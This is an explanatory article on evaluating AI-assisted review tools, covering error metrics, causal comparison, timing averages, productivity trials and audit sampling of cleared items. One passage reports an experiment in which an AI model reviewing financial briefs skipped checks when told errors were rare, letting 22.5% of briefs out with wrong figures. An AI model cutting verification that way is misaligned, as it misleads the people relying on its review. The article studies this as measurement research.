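# Measuring Whether AI-Assisted Review Tools Help Human Reviewers

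## What do AI-assisted review tools do, and what would count as helping?

AI-assisted review is the use of an AI system to support people who check items against a rule. The items may be social media posts, code changes, court filings, medical images or the actions of AI agents. A violation is an item that breaks the rule or contains the defect the reviewer is looking for. Organisations adopt these tools because they have more items than their reviewers can check carefully, and they hope for faster review, fewer missed violations, or both. It is hard to tell whether they got either, because that means comparing the work done with the tool to how the same work would have gone without it, which can't be observed.

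### One case in a Los Angeles queue

Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States, receive as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgment in debt collection cases. A court issues a default judgment for the party that sued when the defendant does not take part, and in this court only 6% of debt defendants respond. That leaves the court's own attorneys to spot bad paperwork. A case file runs to about 55 pages, and in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) estimate that an attorney has about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. When the researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment, they found that 4% had a defect that should have prevented the judgment, such as a claim filed after the legal deadline. In 10% the amount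 should have been lower, and 32% had errors that the plaintiff should have corrected before judgment.

They built a tool for this queue called the Default Assistant. It first converts the scanned pages to text. For each point that needs checking, such as whether the complaint gives the date of the last payment, it retrieves the four or ten pages that look most relevant. A language model picks out the quotes and tables that bear on the point, and the software discards any it cannot find in the original file. The model then uses the rest to write a recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation and links to the source passages. The reviewer can open the page, read the passage, and agree or overrule. The researchers have tried the tool with 66 law students and plan a year-long study in the court.

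### Four uses of a tool

The Default Assistant recommends a decision on every item and leaves a person to decide. Other tools reduce or increase the amount of material the person has to look at.

Some tools sort items by risk so that reviewers can focus where violations are likely. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, and one read each of the others.

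A tool can also act as a second reader, judging each item separately from the person. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of one in a Scottish screening service. The service's radiology readers judged the mammograms of 10,889 women as usual, with two readers per case, without seeing the AI output. In 1,345 cases, the tool had flagged the images but the readers had not recalled the woman, so people reviewed the images again. These extra reviews led to 55 recalls and 11 cancer diagnoses, in addition to the 106 cancers found by routine reading.

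Finally, a tool can approve low-risk items without a person. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that does this for code changes. Most kinds of change have to pass a set of fixed rules, a model that scores the risk of an incident in the live service, and a language model that reads the code. A change that fails any of these goes to a human reviewer. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 of them into the codebase.

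Real systems mix these uses. The language model inside RADAR also writes comments on code for human reviewers. In content moderation, *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) describes AI that filters out clearly violating and clearly harmless posts and leaves the ambiguous ones to experts. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes a later stage, where a model summarises a long comment thread for the moderator and drafts the explanation of the decision. A single post may pass through several tools before a person decides what to do with it.

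How a tool is used can matter as much as which tool is chosen. De Vries and colleagues assessed 17 workflows around one AI system. As an extra reader after two humans, it added 6% to the reading workload. As a replacement for the second human wherever it agreed with the first, it would have cut the workload by up to 44% but missed one cancer that routine reading had found. The replacement workflows were simulations, so they could not show how radiologists would have changed their habits. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) also found that results varied with how the tool was used, across 13 studies and about a million screens. Sorting and auto-clearing designs cut initial reads by 44% to 70% with no measurable loss of cancers detected. Designs that replaced one human reader with the tool also maintained detection, but sometimes just moved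 the work to the people who settle disagreements.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

Suppose reviewers go through 10,000 items, of which 100 are violations. The prevalence, or the share of all items that are violations, is 1%. Suppose also that each item has a gold label, a judgement that everyone agrees to treat as correct, usually one set by several experts. Every decision then falls into one of four categories.

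| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer clears it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 70 caught violations | 30 missed violations | 100 |
| Acceptable item | 200 false alarms | 9,700 correct clearances | 9,900 |
| Total | 270 | 9,730 | 10,000 |

The usual rates all come from this table, and they differ mainly in what they divide by:

- Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of violations that reviewers catch: 70 / 100 = 70%.
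- The missed-violation rate is the rest: 30 / 100 = 30%.
- Specificity is the share of acceptable items that reviewers clear: 9,700 / 9,900 = 98%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are violations: 70 / 270 = 26%.
- The false omission rate is the share of cleared items that are violations: 30 / 9,730 = 0.3%.

The same 30 mistakes therefore give a missed-violation rate of 30% and a false omission rate of about 0.3%. A manager could accurately report that 99.7% of cleared items are clean while a critic accurately complains that nearly a third of violations get through. A reviewer who cleared all 10,000 items unread would still have a false omission rate of only 1%, so any report of "missed" items has to say whether its rate is a share of all violations or of all cleared items.

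In legal document review, people fairly often mistake a low false omission rate for high recall. The field calls this rate the "elusion rate", as in Relativity's *Review validation statistics*. ACEDS, a trade body for legal document specialists, describes a 2024 comparison of two ways to estimate recall. In one instance, low elusion in a sample of only the discarded documents led to a recall estimate of 94%, while a fuller sample gave 65%.

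Overall accuracy has the same weakness. It is 97.7% in the table, but the reviewer who cleared everything unread would score 99%. In the court study, accuracy on the check that the request for judgment matches the original complaint barely moved, from 90% without the Default Assistant to 91% with it. Yet the share of defects caught rose from 11 of 18 to 17 of 18. On the check of the debtor's address, accuracy rose from 85% to 92% while the number of defects caught fell from 13 of 19 to 12. These counts are tiny, and Worledge and colleagues warn against reading much into them, but they show that a change in accuracy may not reflect the change in missed violations.

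Some of these rates change with prevalence even if the reviewer performs the same. If 1,000 of the 10,000 items were violations, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, precision would rise from 26% to 79% and the false omission rate from 0.3% to 3.3%. A test set with an unusually high share of violations will therefore overstate precision. Low precision is not always a fault. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags 10% of code changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 1% of changes cause incidents, the score would flag 1,000 of every 10,000 changes and 60 of those flags would be correct, a precision of 6%. That may be good enough for deciding what to read first, but it would be terrible for deciding what to block.

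### Why a good benchmark score is not enough

Developers usually test a tool on a benchmark, a fixed set of items with known answers. This measures tool-alone review, in which no person takes part. An organisation that employs reviewers also cares how well they do without the tool (unaided review) and with it (assisted review). Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that standalone scores do not show what would happen if a person were given the tool as an aid.

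The performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together can rank in almost any order. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) recounts an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews in which people alone were right 55% of the time, people with the AI 69%, and the AI alone 73%. The tool made people much more accurate, but they were still less accurate with it than the AI was alone. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a coding benchmark on which the AI agent alone solved 0.67% of the tasks, people alone 18.89%, and the two together 31.11%. Choosing tools by standalone score would have ruled out that agent, even though people and the agent solved more tasks together than either did alone.

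Overlap between the tool's catches and the reviewer's is part of the explanation. The reviewer in the table catches 70 violations and misses 30. One tool catches the same 70, and another catches only 40, including 20 that the reviewer missed. The first tool scores higher on the benchmark, 70% to 40%, but finds nothing the reviewer missed. With the second, a reviewer who still caught the original 70 and accepted every correct flag would reach 90. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) formalizes this in a model where the benefit depends on the AI's accuracy, how much its evidence repeats what the human already has, and how the human combines that evidence with their own.

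That last part is about reviewers' behaviour, which no benchmark measures. Reviewers may ignore good flags, or accept wrong ones where they would have been right unaided (over-reliance). It is not always obvious which behaviour a result reflects. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), reviewers of AI-generated advertisements accepted 75% of the tool's findings about how the product looked, although its precision was only 46% when measured against labels from people who had not seen its output. The reviewers may have accepted wrong flags, or the flags may have pointed them to real defects that the unaided labellers missed. We can't tell which from those two numbers alone.

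The form of the help matters too. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports gains of 16 to 24 percentage points for people working with an AI, even one that scored below the typical person. In a second dataset, where the AI gave one-way advice, as most review tools do, people gained nothing on questions the AI got wrong.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents collect results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone. Results varied enormously between experiments, so neither average reliably predicts the effect in a particular review queue. Still, it seems that AI assistance will probably improve on unaided review but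 probably won't outperform both the reviewer alone and the AI alone.

### Help as a difference between two workflows

A tool helps if people review the same kind of items better with it than without it. "Better" may mean taking less time or missing fewer violations, and a tool can improve one while worsening the other. Whether the tool alone would do better still is a separate question, which matters for deciding whether to keep the human reviewer. Khosravi and Huo reanalysed six clinical settings. In all six, clinicians scored higher with assistance than without it, though in two the difference was within the noise, and the model alone scored higher than the assisted clinicians.

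The comparison has to cover the whole workflow, because errors accumulate at each stage. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, give the arithmetic for legal document review, where the aim is to find every relevant document. If the tool sends reviewers 85% of the relevant documents, and they recognise 85% of those, the process finds 72% of the relevant documents (85% × 85%). Someone who checked only the tool would report 85%. Whether 72% is good depends on the alternative. In an earlier experiment by Grossman and Cormack, human reviewers found 59% on average.

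The items being compared also have to be of the same kind. Code changes that went through RADAR caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, but RADAR selects changes that look safe, so most of that gap might have existed without RADAR.

A review tool's effect on a single item cannot be observed directly. Let Y(1) be the result when a reviewer handles the item with the tool, such as the minutes spent or whether a violation was missed, and let Y(0) be the result without it. The tool's effect on that item is Y(1) − Y(0), but only one of the two results ever happens. Giving the item to the same reviewer again does not recover the other result, since the reviewer may remember the item, and a different reviewer brings different skill. The problem is harder in a live deployment, because only assisted review leaves a record and, as Khosravi and Huo stress, every replay without the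 tool takes expert time.

An evaluation can estimate the tool's average effect, which is the mean of Y(1) over many items minus the mean of Y(0) over many comparable ones, ideally with the tool assigned to items at random. Wang and Baiocchi define the target as the outcome if every decision had assistance minus the outcome if none did. They specify "every" and "none" because exposure to the tool changes reviewers. Someone who used it all morning may read differently in the afternoon, even with it switched off.

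Sometimes the decision also prevents anyone from learning the right answer. A judge who demands cash bail never learns how the defendant would have behaved without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a way to measure a tool's effect on errors anyway. If the truth comes out only for items that reviewers clear, an organisation can count missed violations and correct clearances, but not false alarms. It can, however, show reviewers the tool's output on a random half of a large set of items. Both halves will contain about the same number of acceptable items, each of which ends up as either a correct clearance or a false alarm. If the assisted half has 50 more correct clearances, it must have about 50 fewer false alarms. The organisation can therefore estimate the difference in errors between the halves without knowing the total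 in either.

In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges saw a risk tool's bail recommendation in a random selection of cases. Their decisions differed from the recommendation in about 25% of cases when they saw it, compared with 30% when they didn't. Seeing the recommendation moved their decisions towards it, but they were wrong about as often as they were without it.

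## How should review time be measured?

Review time is the time a reviewer spends working on an item, but a tool can move some of that work outside the period being timed. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who each get an AI draft of a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst looks far more productive only because the timing stopped before anyone had to deal with the two wrong figures.

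### What the clock can cover

| Part of the time | Who spends it | What a tool can do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Active reading | The reviewer | Cut it by pointing to the right page, or add to it with explanations that also need reading |
| Waiting for the tool | The reviewer | Create it, since unaided review has none |
| Idle time | The reviewer | Increase it, if attention drifts during the waits |
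| Queue time | Nobody, since the item just sits there | Cut it for items ranked first and increase it for the rest |
| Rework | The reviewer | Increase it, if first decisions are more often wrong |
| Appeals | Appeals staff and the person appealing | Increase them with false alarms, or cut them with better decisions |
| Repairs | Whoever finds a missed violation later | Increase them with misses, or cut them with catches |

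Which parts of review time to count depends on the decision being made. Someone working out how many staff to hire needs the working minutes of everybody involved, including the people who handle appeals and repairs. A team dealing with posts that spread within hours also needs queue time. A tool that sorts posts by risk might cut a dangerous post's wait from two days to ten minutes, while the moderator still takes four minutes to read it. Combining queue time and working time into one number would hide the fact that only the wait got shorter.

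In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a trial of AI coding tools, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked developers to record only their active time. Two and a half hours of work spread over a week counted as two and a half hours, and a three-day wait for a colleague's review was excluded. Developers did include the time they spent fixing problems the colleague raised, which averaged 15 minutes per task when they could use AI and 9 minutes when they could not, a difference that could be due to chance. The colleague's own reviewing time was not counted.

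Leaving out the colleague's time could matter a lot. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites activity data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than developers' output. The data have no comparison group, so AI may not be responsible for all of these changes. Still, anyone who timed only the people writing the code would have recorded the gain and missed the extra work for reviewers.

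Idle time is harder to classify. Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings of a sample of tasks and found that developers who could use AI spent about 4% of their time waiting for it and 9% checking and cleaning up its output. They also spent a somewhat larger share of their time idle than developers did without AI. One developer said he used Twitter while he waited for the AI. Subtracting all idle time is reasonable because it isn't work, but it may also remove delays caused by the tool. Logging idle time separately and reporting the result with and without it is safer.

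Time spent on a task is harder to measure when people do other useful work while they wait. In a trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, some developers found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they had worked on something else while an AI agent ran (METR, 2026). Elapsed time would overstate the effort on that task, but counting only the minutes of visible activity could understate it.

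METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoided some of this by giving everyone the same task and a budget of eight hours of active human time. METR randomly assigned each person one of two AI models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older one, Opus 4.6, achieved in eight. This 1.8-times speed-up is only a comparison between the two models, since the pilot had no unaided group. A review team could do a simple version of this by giving reviewers a fixed batch of items and timing the whole shift. The total stays accurate even if reviewers switch between items while the tool runs.

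### Three averages that can disagree

Suppose a reviewer could review the same three court filings with and without a tool, and forget the first attempt before starting the second.

| Filing | Without the tool | With the tool | Ratio (with / without) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 minutes | 8 minutes | 2.0 |
| Medium | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 1.0 |
| Long | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.5 |
| Total | 44 minutes | 33 minutes | |

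There are three common ways to summarise this:

- The mean of ratios averages the last column: (2 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 = 1.17. Reviews take 17% longer with the tool.
- The geometric mean ratio multiplies the ratios and takes the root that matches their number, here the cube root: ∛(2 × 1 × 0.5) = 1. The tool makes no difference.
- The ratio of means divides the average time with the tool by the average time without it: 11 / 14.67 = 0.75. Reviews take 25% less time with the tool.

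All three calculations are correct. The mean of ratios gives the short filing as much weight as the long one, and it can also give contradictory results. Inverting the ratios to express speed instead of time gives 0.5, 1 and 2, which again average 1.17, so the same data show that the tool makes reviews both 17% longer and 17% faster. The geometric mean avoids this because a doubling and a halving cancel out. It describes the proportional change on a typical item, and researchers often estimate it by running a regression on the logarithm of time.

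A manager can use the ratio of means to work out how many hours the tool saves in total. Lijo recommends it for that reason, and it does seem the right choice for staffing decisions. The ratio depends heavily on case mix, the proportions of different kinds of item in the queue. If the queue held ten short filings for every long one, the tool in the table would increase 70 minutes of work to 95.

Time limits can distort any of these averages. Suppose the evaluator stops every review at 20 minutes and averages only the finished ones. The long filing drops out of the unaided group, whose average falls to 7 minutes, while the assisted average stays at 11. The tool then appears to make reviews 57% longer. Recording the interrupted review as 20 minutes is better but still shrinks the saving from 25% to 3%. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a similar weakness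 in METR's measurements of how long software tasks take people, where most people in effect had to stop at eight hours and the averages covered only successful attempts. A study of reviewers should let slow reviews finish where it can, and otherwise report how many reviews in each group hit the limit.

### METR's early-2025 trial

The trial by Becker and colleagues shows with real data how much the choice of average matters. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, in open-source projects they had worked on for about five years. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. Because the developers had already defined the tasks, they could not make the AI look good by splitting the work into smaller pieces. Developers using AI mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with the models Claude 3.5 and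 3.7 Sonnet.

In METR's original trial, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The result applies to early-2025 tools used by developers who knew their code extremely well. By February 2026, METR thought developers were probably getting more of a speed-up from AI than a year earlier, but its follow-up trial provided only weak evidence of how much.

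The 19% is a geometric mean ratio. Lijo reproduced it from the public data and also calculated the ratio of ordinary means, which was 24%. That figure is higher because times varied more when developers could use AI, which raises the ordinary mean more than the geometric mean. Without an adjustment for task difficulty, the ratio of ordinary means is 34%, a figure Becker and colleagues also reported. "19% slower" and "24% more hours" are both fair summaries of this trial, but 34% is less fair because the AI group's tasks were, by chance, somewhat harder. Developers had expected those tasks to take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others.

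The evidence for any slowdown is also a little weaker than the original interval suggests. The study had only 16 developers, so the result depends on how the analyst allows for differences between them. Lijo used a method designed for small groups and got an interval from −0.2% to 42%, which just includes zero.

It is even harder to say how often the AI helped. Each developer did each task once, so nobody knows how long a task done with AI would have taken without it, or the reverse. Suppose the six times in the table of filings came from six different filings, three reviewed with the tool (8, 10 and 15 minutes) and three without (4, 10 and 30 minutes). If the assisted reviews would otherwise have taken 4, 10 and 30 minutes respectively, the tool helped once. If they would have taken 10, 30 and 4, it helped twice. Both are consistent with the data. Lijo applied the same reasoning to METR's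 trial and found that AI may have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. Timing two groups of items is therefore not enough to support a claim that a tool "speeds up most reviews", even if random assignment has established the average effect.

### Asking people how much time they saved

The developers in the trial predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20%. It had actually added 19%, so they misjudged its effect by about 40 percentage points. Outside experts did no better. Economists predicted a 39% cut and machine learning researchers predicted 38%.

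The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the real times (about 0.6). On tasks with usable screen recordings, their own time records also showed nearly the same slowdown as the recordings (24% versus 25%). But they misjudged how their work compared with work they hadn't done. Reviewers can probably log their own minutes reliably enough, but an evaluator should not ask them how much slower they would have been without the tool.

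Researchers often ask people how much faster they work with AI because surveys are cheap to run. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked how much more valuable their work had become, which it considers closer to what matters. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

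METR has doubts about these numbers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and its own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR was able to check public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. None of this proves that the typical answer is wrong. The tools had improved a great deal since early 2025, and people may well have been working much faster, but a survey can't establish how much faster.

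### Estimates from work logs

Another approach is to have a language model read records of AI-assisted work and estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI. METR tried this on 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff using the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. The model estimated the unaided time for the work that succeeded. The analysis measured the actual time by counting every ten-minute window in which the person typed at least one message. The estimated time without AI ranged from about 1.5 times the actual time for one person to 13 times for another.

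METR treats those figures as a soft upper bound. It had only 34 human estimates to check the model against, and the model's estimates were typically off by a factor of two or three, usually too high. The activity windows would also be a problem for measuring review time, because a reviewer may read a long file for half an hour without typing, and the method would record no time.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, applied a similar method to 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three models estimated how long each code change merged into the project would have taken without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the days on which someone contributed included work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. The models agreed well about which changes were bigger, but on the median change the highest estimate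 was 2.5 times the lowest. The method may therefore be good enough to show a trend, but it is a poor way to measure how many hours AI saved. Epoch AI also calls its result an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or built something else.

### When the tasks change

When AI makes a task faster, people do more of it, including work they would not otherwise have done. METR (2026) calls this task substitution and gives an example. An engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four code changes, at an hour each. AI then halves the time a code change takes, while documents take as long as before. The engineer still spends four hours on each type of work, and now produces four documents and eight code changes.

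There are two ways to calculate the gain. The old day's work, which took eight hours, would now take six (4 × 1 + 4 × ½), so the engineer is 33% faster. The new day's work takes eight hours and would once have taken twelve (4 × 1 + 8 × 1), so the engineer is 50% faster. If people divide their time sensibly, the gain in the value of their work lies somewhere between the two. A larger speedup widens the range. In a second example, where code changes once took five hours and now take one, the two figures are 67% and 200%.

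Log-based estimates give the higher figure because they count tasks that people would not have done without AI. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks". In a small sample from METR's transcript study, they made up about 47% of the estimated time one person's work would have taken unaided. Similarly, a moderator who gets an AI summary of every linked page may start checking links that nobody used to open. That could improve review, but it doesn't save the hours the checks would have taken by hand, because no one would have spent them.

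Counting output has the same weakness. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, asked what that implies for researchers' total output. If coding took up half their time before AI, and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic model raises eight to the power of one half, giving a 2.8-fold increase in total output. Kwa's central guess is about 2.5, and the reasons it might be lower include wordier code and barely useful code. Others at METR disagree with the analysis. A review team would need to discount counts such as "items closed per day" or "comments written" in a similar way. Choosing the items and the required checks before anyone gets the tool, as Becker and colleagues did with their tasks, removes most of the problem.

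### Checking time limits the speed-up

If a person has to check what the tool produces, the checking limits how much time the tool can save. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that OpenAI built from the work of professionals in 44 occupations. It reports that an expert needed 404 minutes on average to do one of the tasks, and that a second expert needed 109 minutes to assess a finished piece of work. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, which makes it about 90 times faster than the expert if the time spent on assessment is left out.

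But someone has to read the result, and experts preferred GPT-5's work to the human version 39% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues assume that in the other 61% of cases the expert reads the draft, rejects it and does the whole task by hand. The expected time is then 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, so the speed-up is 404 / 360, or 1.12 times. If the expert instead keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, the speed-up rises to 1.39 times.

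Those estimates are probably too low, since a rejected draft may need only a small repair. Lijo therefore calculated the best case, in which no draft needs any repair, as 404 / (4.5 + 109) = 3.6. A perfect model that answered instantly would only raise this to 3.7. The limit depends on the 109 minutes of checking rather than on how good the model is, so it doesn't matter here that GPT-5 is an old model by now. The checking time may shrink as people get used to reviewing AI work.

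The speed-up from a tool can't exceed the unaided review time divided by the time reviewers spend instructing the tool, waiting for it and checking its output. The Los Angeles court's attorneys have about four minutes per case. If they spent two of those minutes reading the Default Assistant's recommendations and opening the passages it cites, the tool could at most halve their review time, however accurate it was. Reviewers checking the output also have to look for defects the tool missed, which takes time even when every flag is right. Making the output quicker to verify may therefore save more time than making it more accurate.

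A reviewer can save time by checking less. Lijo tested this with an AI model as the reviewer of 40 AI-written financial briefs, 30% of which contained a planted error. When told the true error rate, the reviewer let no errors through. When told the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The experiment did not test people, but it shows how measuring time alone can make worse review look like a large improvement. Studies therefore have to report any time saving alongside the error rate after review for the same items. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error does.

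## How can missed violations be counted?

Review logs record what reviewers caught but not what they missed, because nobody normally rechecks a cleared item. In the earlier example of 10,000 items, the 30 missed violations would stay hidden among the 9,730 cleared ones. Counting catches doesn't solve this, because if reviewers catch 80 violations in the month after a tool arrives, up from 70, they may be missing fewer or there may have been more to find.

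### Auditing cleared items

The most direct method is to audit a random sample of cleared items. A careful reviewer judges them again without knowing the first decision. Mixing in some flagged items keeps this reviewer from assuming that everything is fine. The share of sampled cleared items that turn out to be violations estimates the false omission rate. Multiplying this rate by the total number of cleared items gives the estimated number of misses, and dividing catches by catches plus misses gives the estimated sensitivity. Similarly, cervical screening standards from the Wadsworth Center (2016), New York State's public health laboratory, require laboratories to re-examine at least 10% of the slides that each screener calls negative.

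Misses are rare, so an audit may not find any. Suppose an auditor checks 300 cleared items and finds no violations. The false omission rate may still be above zero, because a true rate of 0.5% would produce this result about a fifth of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give a rule for estimating how high the rate could be. If something has not happened in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n, as long as n is more than 30. This "rule of three" works because, if the true rate is p, the chance of finding no violations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3.

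If 300 audited items contain no violations, the upper limit is 3/300, or 1%. Among 10,000 cleared items, that allows up to 100 misses. If the reviewers caught 50 violations, there could be 150 in total, so sensitivity could be anywhere from 33% (50/150) to 100%. This rules out very low sensitivity, but the range is too wide to show whether the review process is good or poor.

Demonstrating high sensitivity takes a lot more work. To show that these reviewers catch at least 90% of violations, the auditor would have to rule out more than five misses, which takes about 3,900 audits that find no missed violations. The rule of three gives 5,000, but it overstates the number when the sample is a large part of the whole. Lijo does the same calculation for AI drafts. Someone who wants to stop checking them once the error rate is below 0.85% would first need to check 352 drafts without finding an error.

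An organisation that audits itself may prefer to audit a smaller sample. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, points out that a small sample is less likely to turn up a miss, so anyone who reports only a single best estimate can look better by auditing less. Reporting a confidence interval removes that advantage, because a smaller sample makes the interval wider.

Even an audit that finds several misses may leave a wide range of possible totals. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in legal review on samples of 2,399 documents, which are enough to estimate the false omission rate to within two percentage points. In the example with 30 misses, a sample of that size would contain about seven of them, which is consistent with a total of about 11 to 58 misses. Sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 55% to 86%.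 Grossman and Cormack complain in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) that people in the industry quote the 2% margin as if it applied to recall, when the margin for recall is several times larger.

Small audits also tend to make review look better than it is. In one of Webber's examples, a search finds 1,000 relevant documents and leaves another 3,000 among the 100,000 it didn't return, so its recall is 25%. If an auditor samples 100 of the returned documents and 100 of the unreturned ones, the recall estimates average 31%. The average is too high because a sample with few missed documents raises the estimate much more than a sample with many lowers it. About one sample in 20 would contain no missed documents and give an estimate of 100%. The standard formula for the interval also works badly, so Webber recommends simulating the range of totals that fit the two samples instead.

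To find out whether a tool changed the number of misses, auditors have to check cleared items from both assisted and unaided review, without knowing which type of review each item received. This requires auditing far more items than checking a single workflow does. If a tool cut misses from 30 to 20 in every 10,000 cleared items, auditors would need to check about 39,000 items from each workflow to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

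### Sampling risky items more heavily

Auditors can learn more from the same number of checks by sampling more heavily where violations are likely, then correcting for the uneven sampling. Suppose a risk score divides 10,000 cleared items into 1,000 high-risk and 9,000 low-risk items. The auditor checks 500 of each and finds ten violations among the high-risk items and one among the low-risk items. Each high-risk item in the sample represents two cleared items, and each low-risk item represents 18. The estimated number of misses is therefore 10 × 2 + 1 × 18 = 38, or 0.38% of cleared items. Without the reweighting, the estimate would be 11 in 1,000, or 1.1%.

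The safe items have to stay in the sample, because a tool's worst errors are the violations that it scores as safe. But these items can also make the estimate fragile. Here, the single violation in the safe group accounts for almost half of the 38.

Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, uses a more flexible version of this method every day. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how it estimates the share of views that went to posts violating a given policy. A post that a million people saw counts a million times as much as a post that one person saw. The estimate covers everything that stayed visible, including posts that no person ever reviewed, but an organisation could apply the same method to cleared items alone. It works as follows:

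1. Each post that anyone saw that day gets a sampling weight, w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε). C is the number of views, and s is a risk score from the models Pinterest uses to enforce its policies. The exponents ν and γ control how much views and risk matter, and Pinterest sets both to 1. The small constant ε gives even the safest-looking post some chance of selection. Posts without a score get a substitute, such as the day's median.
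2. The system draws a random sample of m posts. The probability of drawing a given post is p = w / (the sum of all weights). Typical values of m are between 10,000 and 100,000 a day, depending on the policy.
3. A language model reads each sampled post along with the policy, and labels it as violating (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0). The risk score plays no part in the label.
4. The system undoes the uneven sampling by dividing by p. The estimated prevalence is θ̂ = Σ(C × Y / p) / Σ(C / p), summed over the sampled posts.
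5. For the interval, it calculates e = (C × Y − θ̂ × C) / p for each sampled post, which measures how far that post pulls the estimate up or down. The standard error is the standard deviation of e, divided by √m and by the average of C / p. The 95% interval is θ̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

With both exponents set to 1, the views almost exactly cancel out in step 4, and each sampled post counts in inverse proportion to its risk score. A violation with a score of 0.01 counts 50 times as much as one with a score of 0.5.

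Pinterest's samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations when it used the risk score to select posts. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, using the score narrowed the interval by 46%. But relying too heavily on risk makes the estimate less precise. With γ at 4, a fifth of the sampled posts were violations, yet the interval was almost three times as wide as with γ at 1, because a few posts with tiny selection probabilities dominated the estimate. Dobi and colleagues check for this using the effective sample size, (Σa)² / Σa², where a = C / p. This is roughly the number of equally weighted posts that would give the same precision. With γ at 4, it was about 1% of the number of labels.

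When the researchers made the risk score less accurate in the simulation, the estimates stayed correct on average, but the intervals became up to 63% wider. An evaluator can therefore use a review tool's own scores to choose what to audit, even to count that tool's misses, as long as every item has a known chance of selection and the labels come from a source other than the tool.

Pinterest's typical set-ups can detect week-to-week changes in prevalence of about 5% to 6.5%. For many policies, though, ambiguous cases and shifts in what people post affect the daily estimates more than sampling error does, and labelling more posts won't fix the ambiguity or the shifts.

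### When the labels are wrong

When violations are rare, an estimate of their prevalence is extremely sensitive to labelling mistakes. If the true prevalence is θ, and a labeller has sensitivity r and false positive rate f (the share of acceptable items it marks as violations), the measured prevalence will be r × θ + f × (1 − θ).

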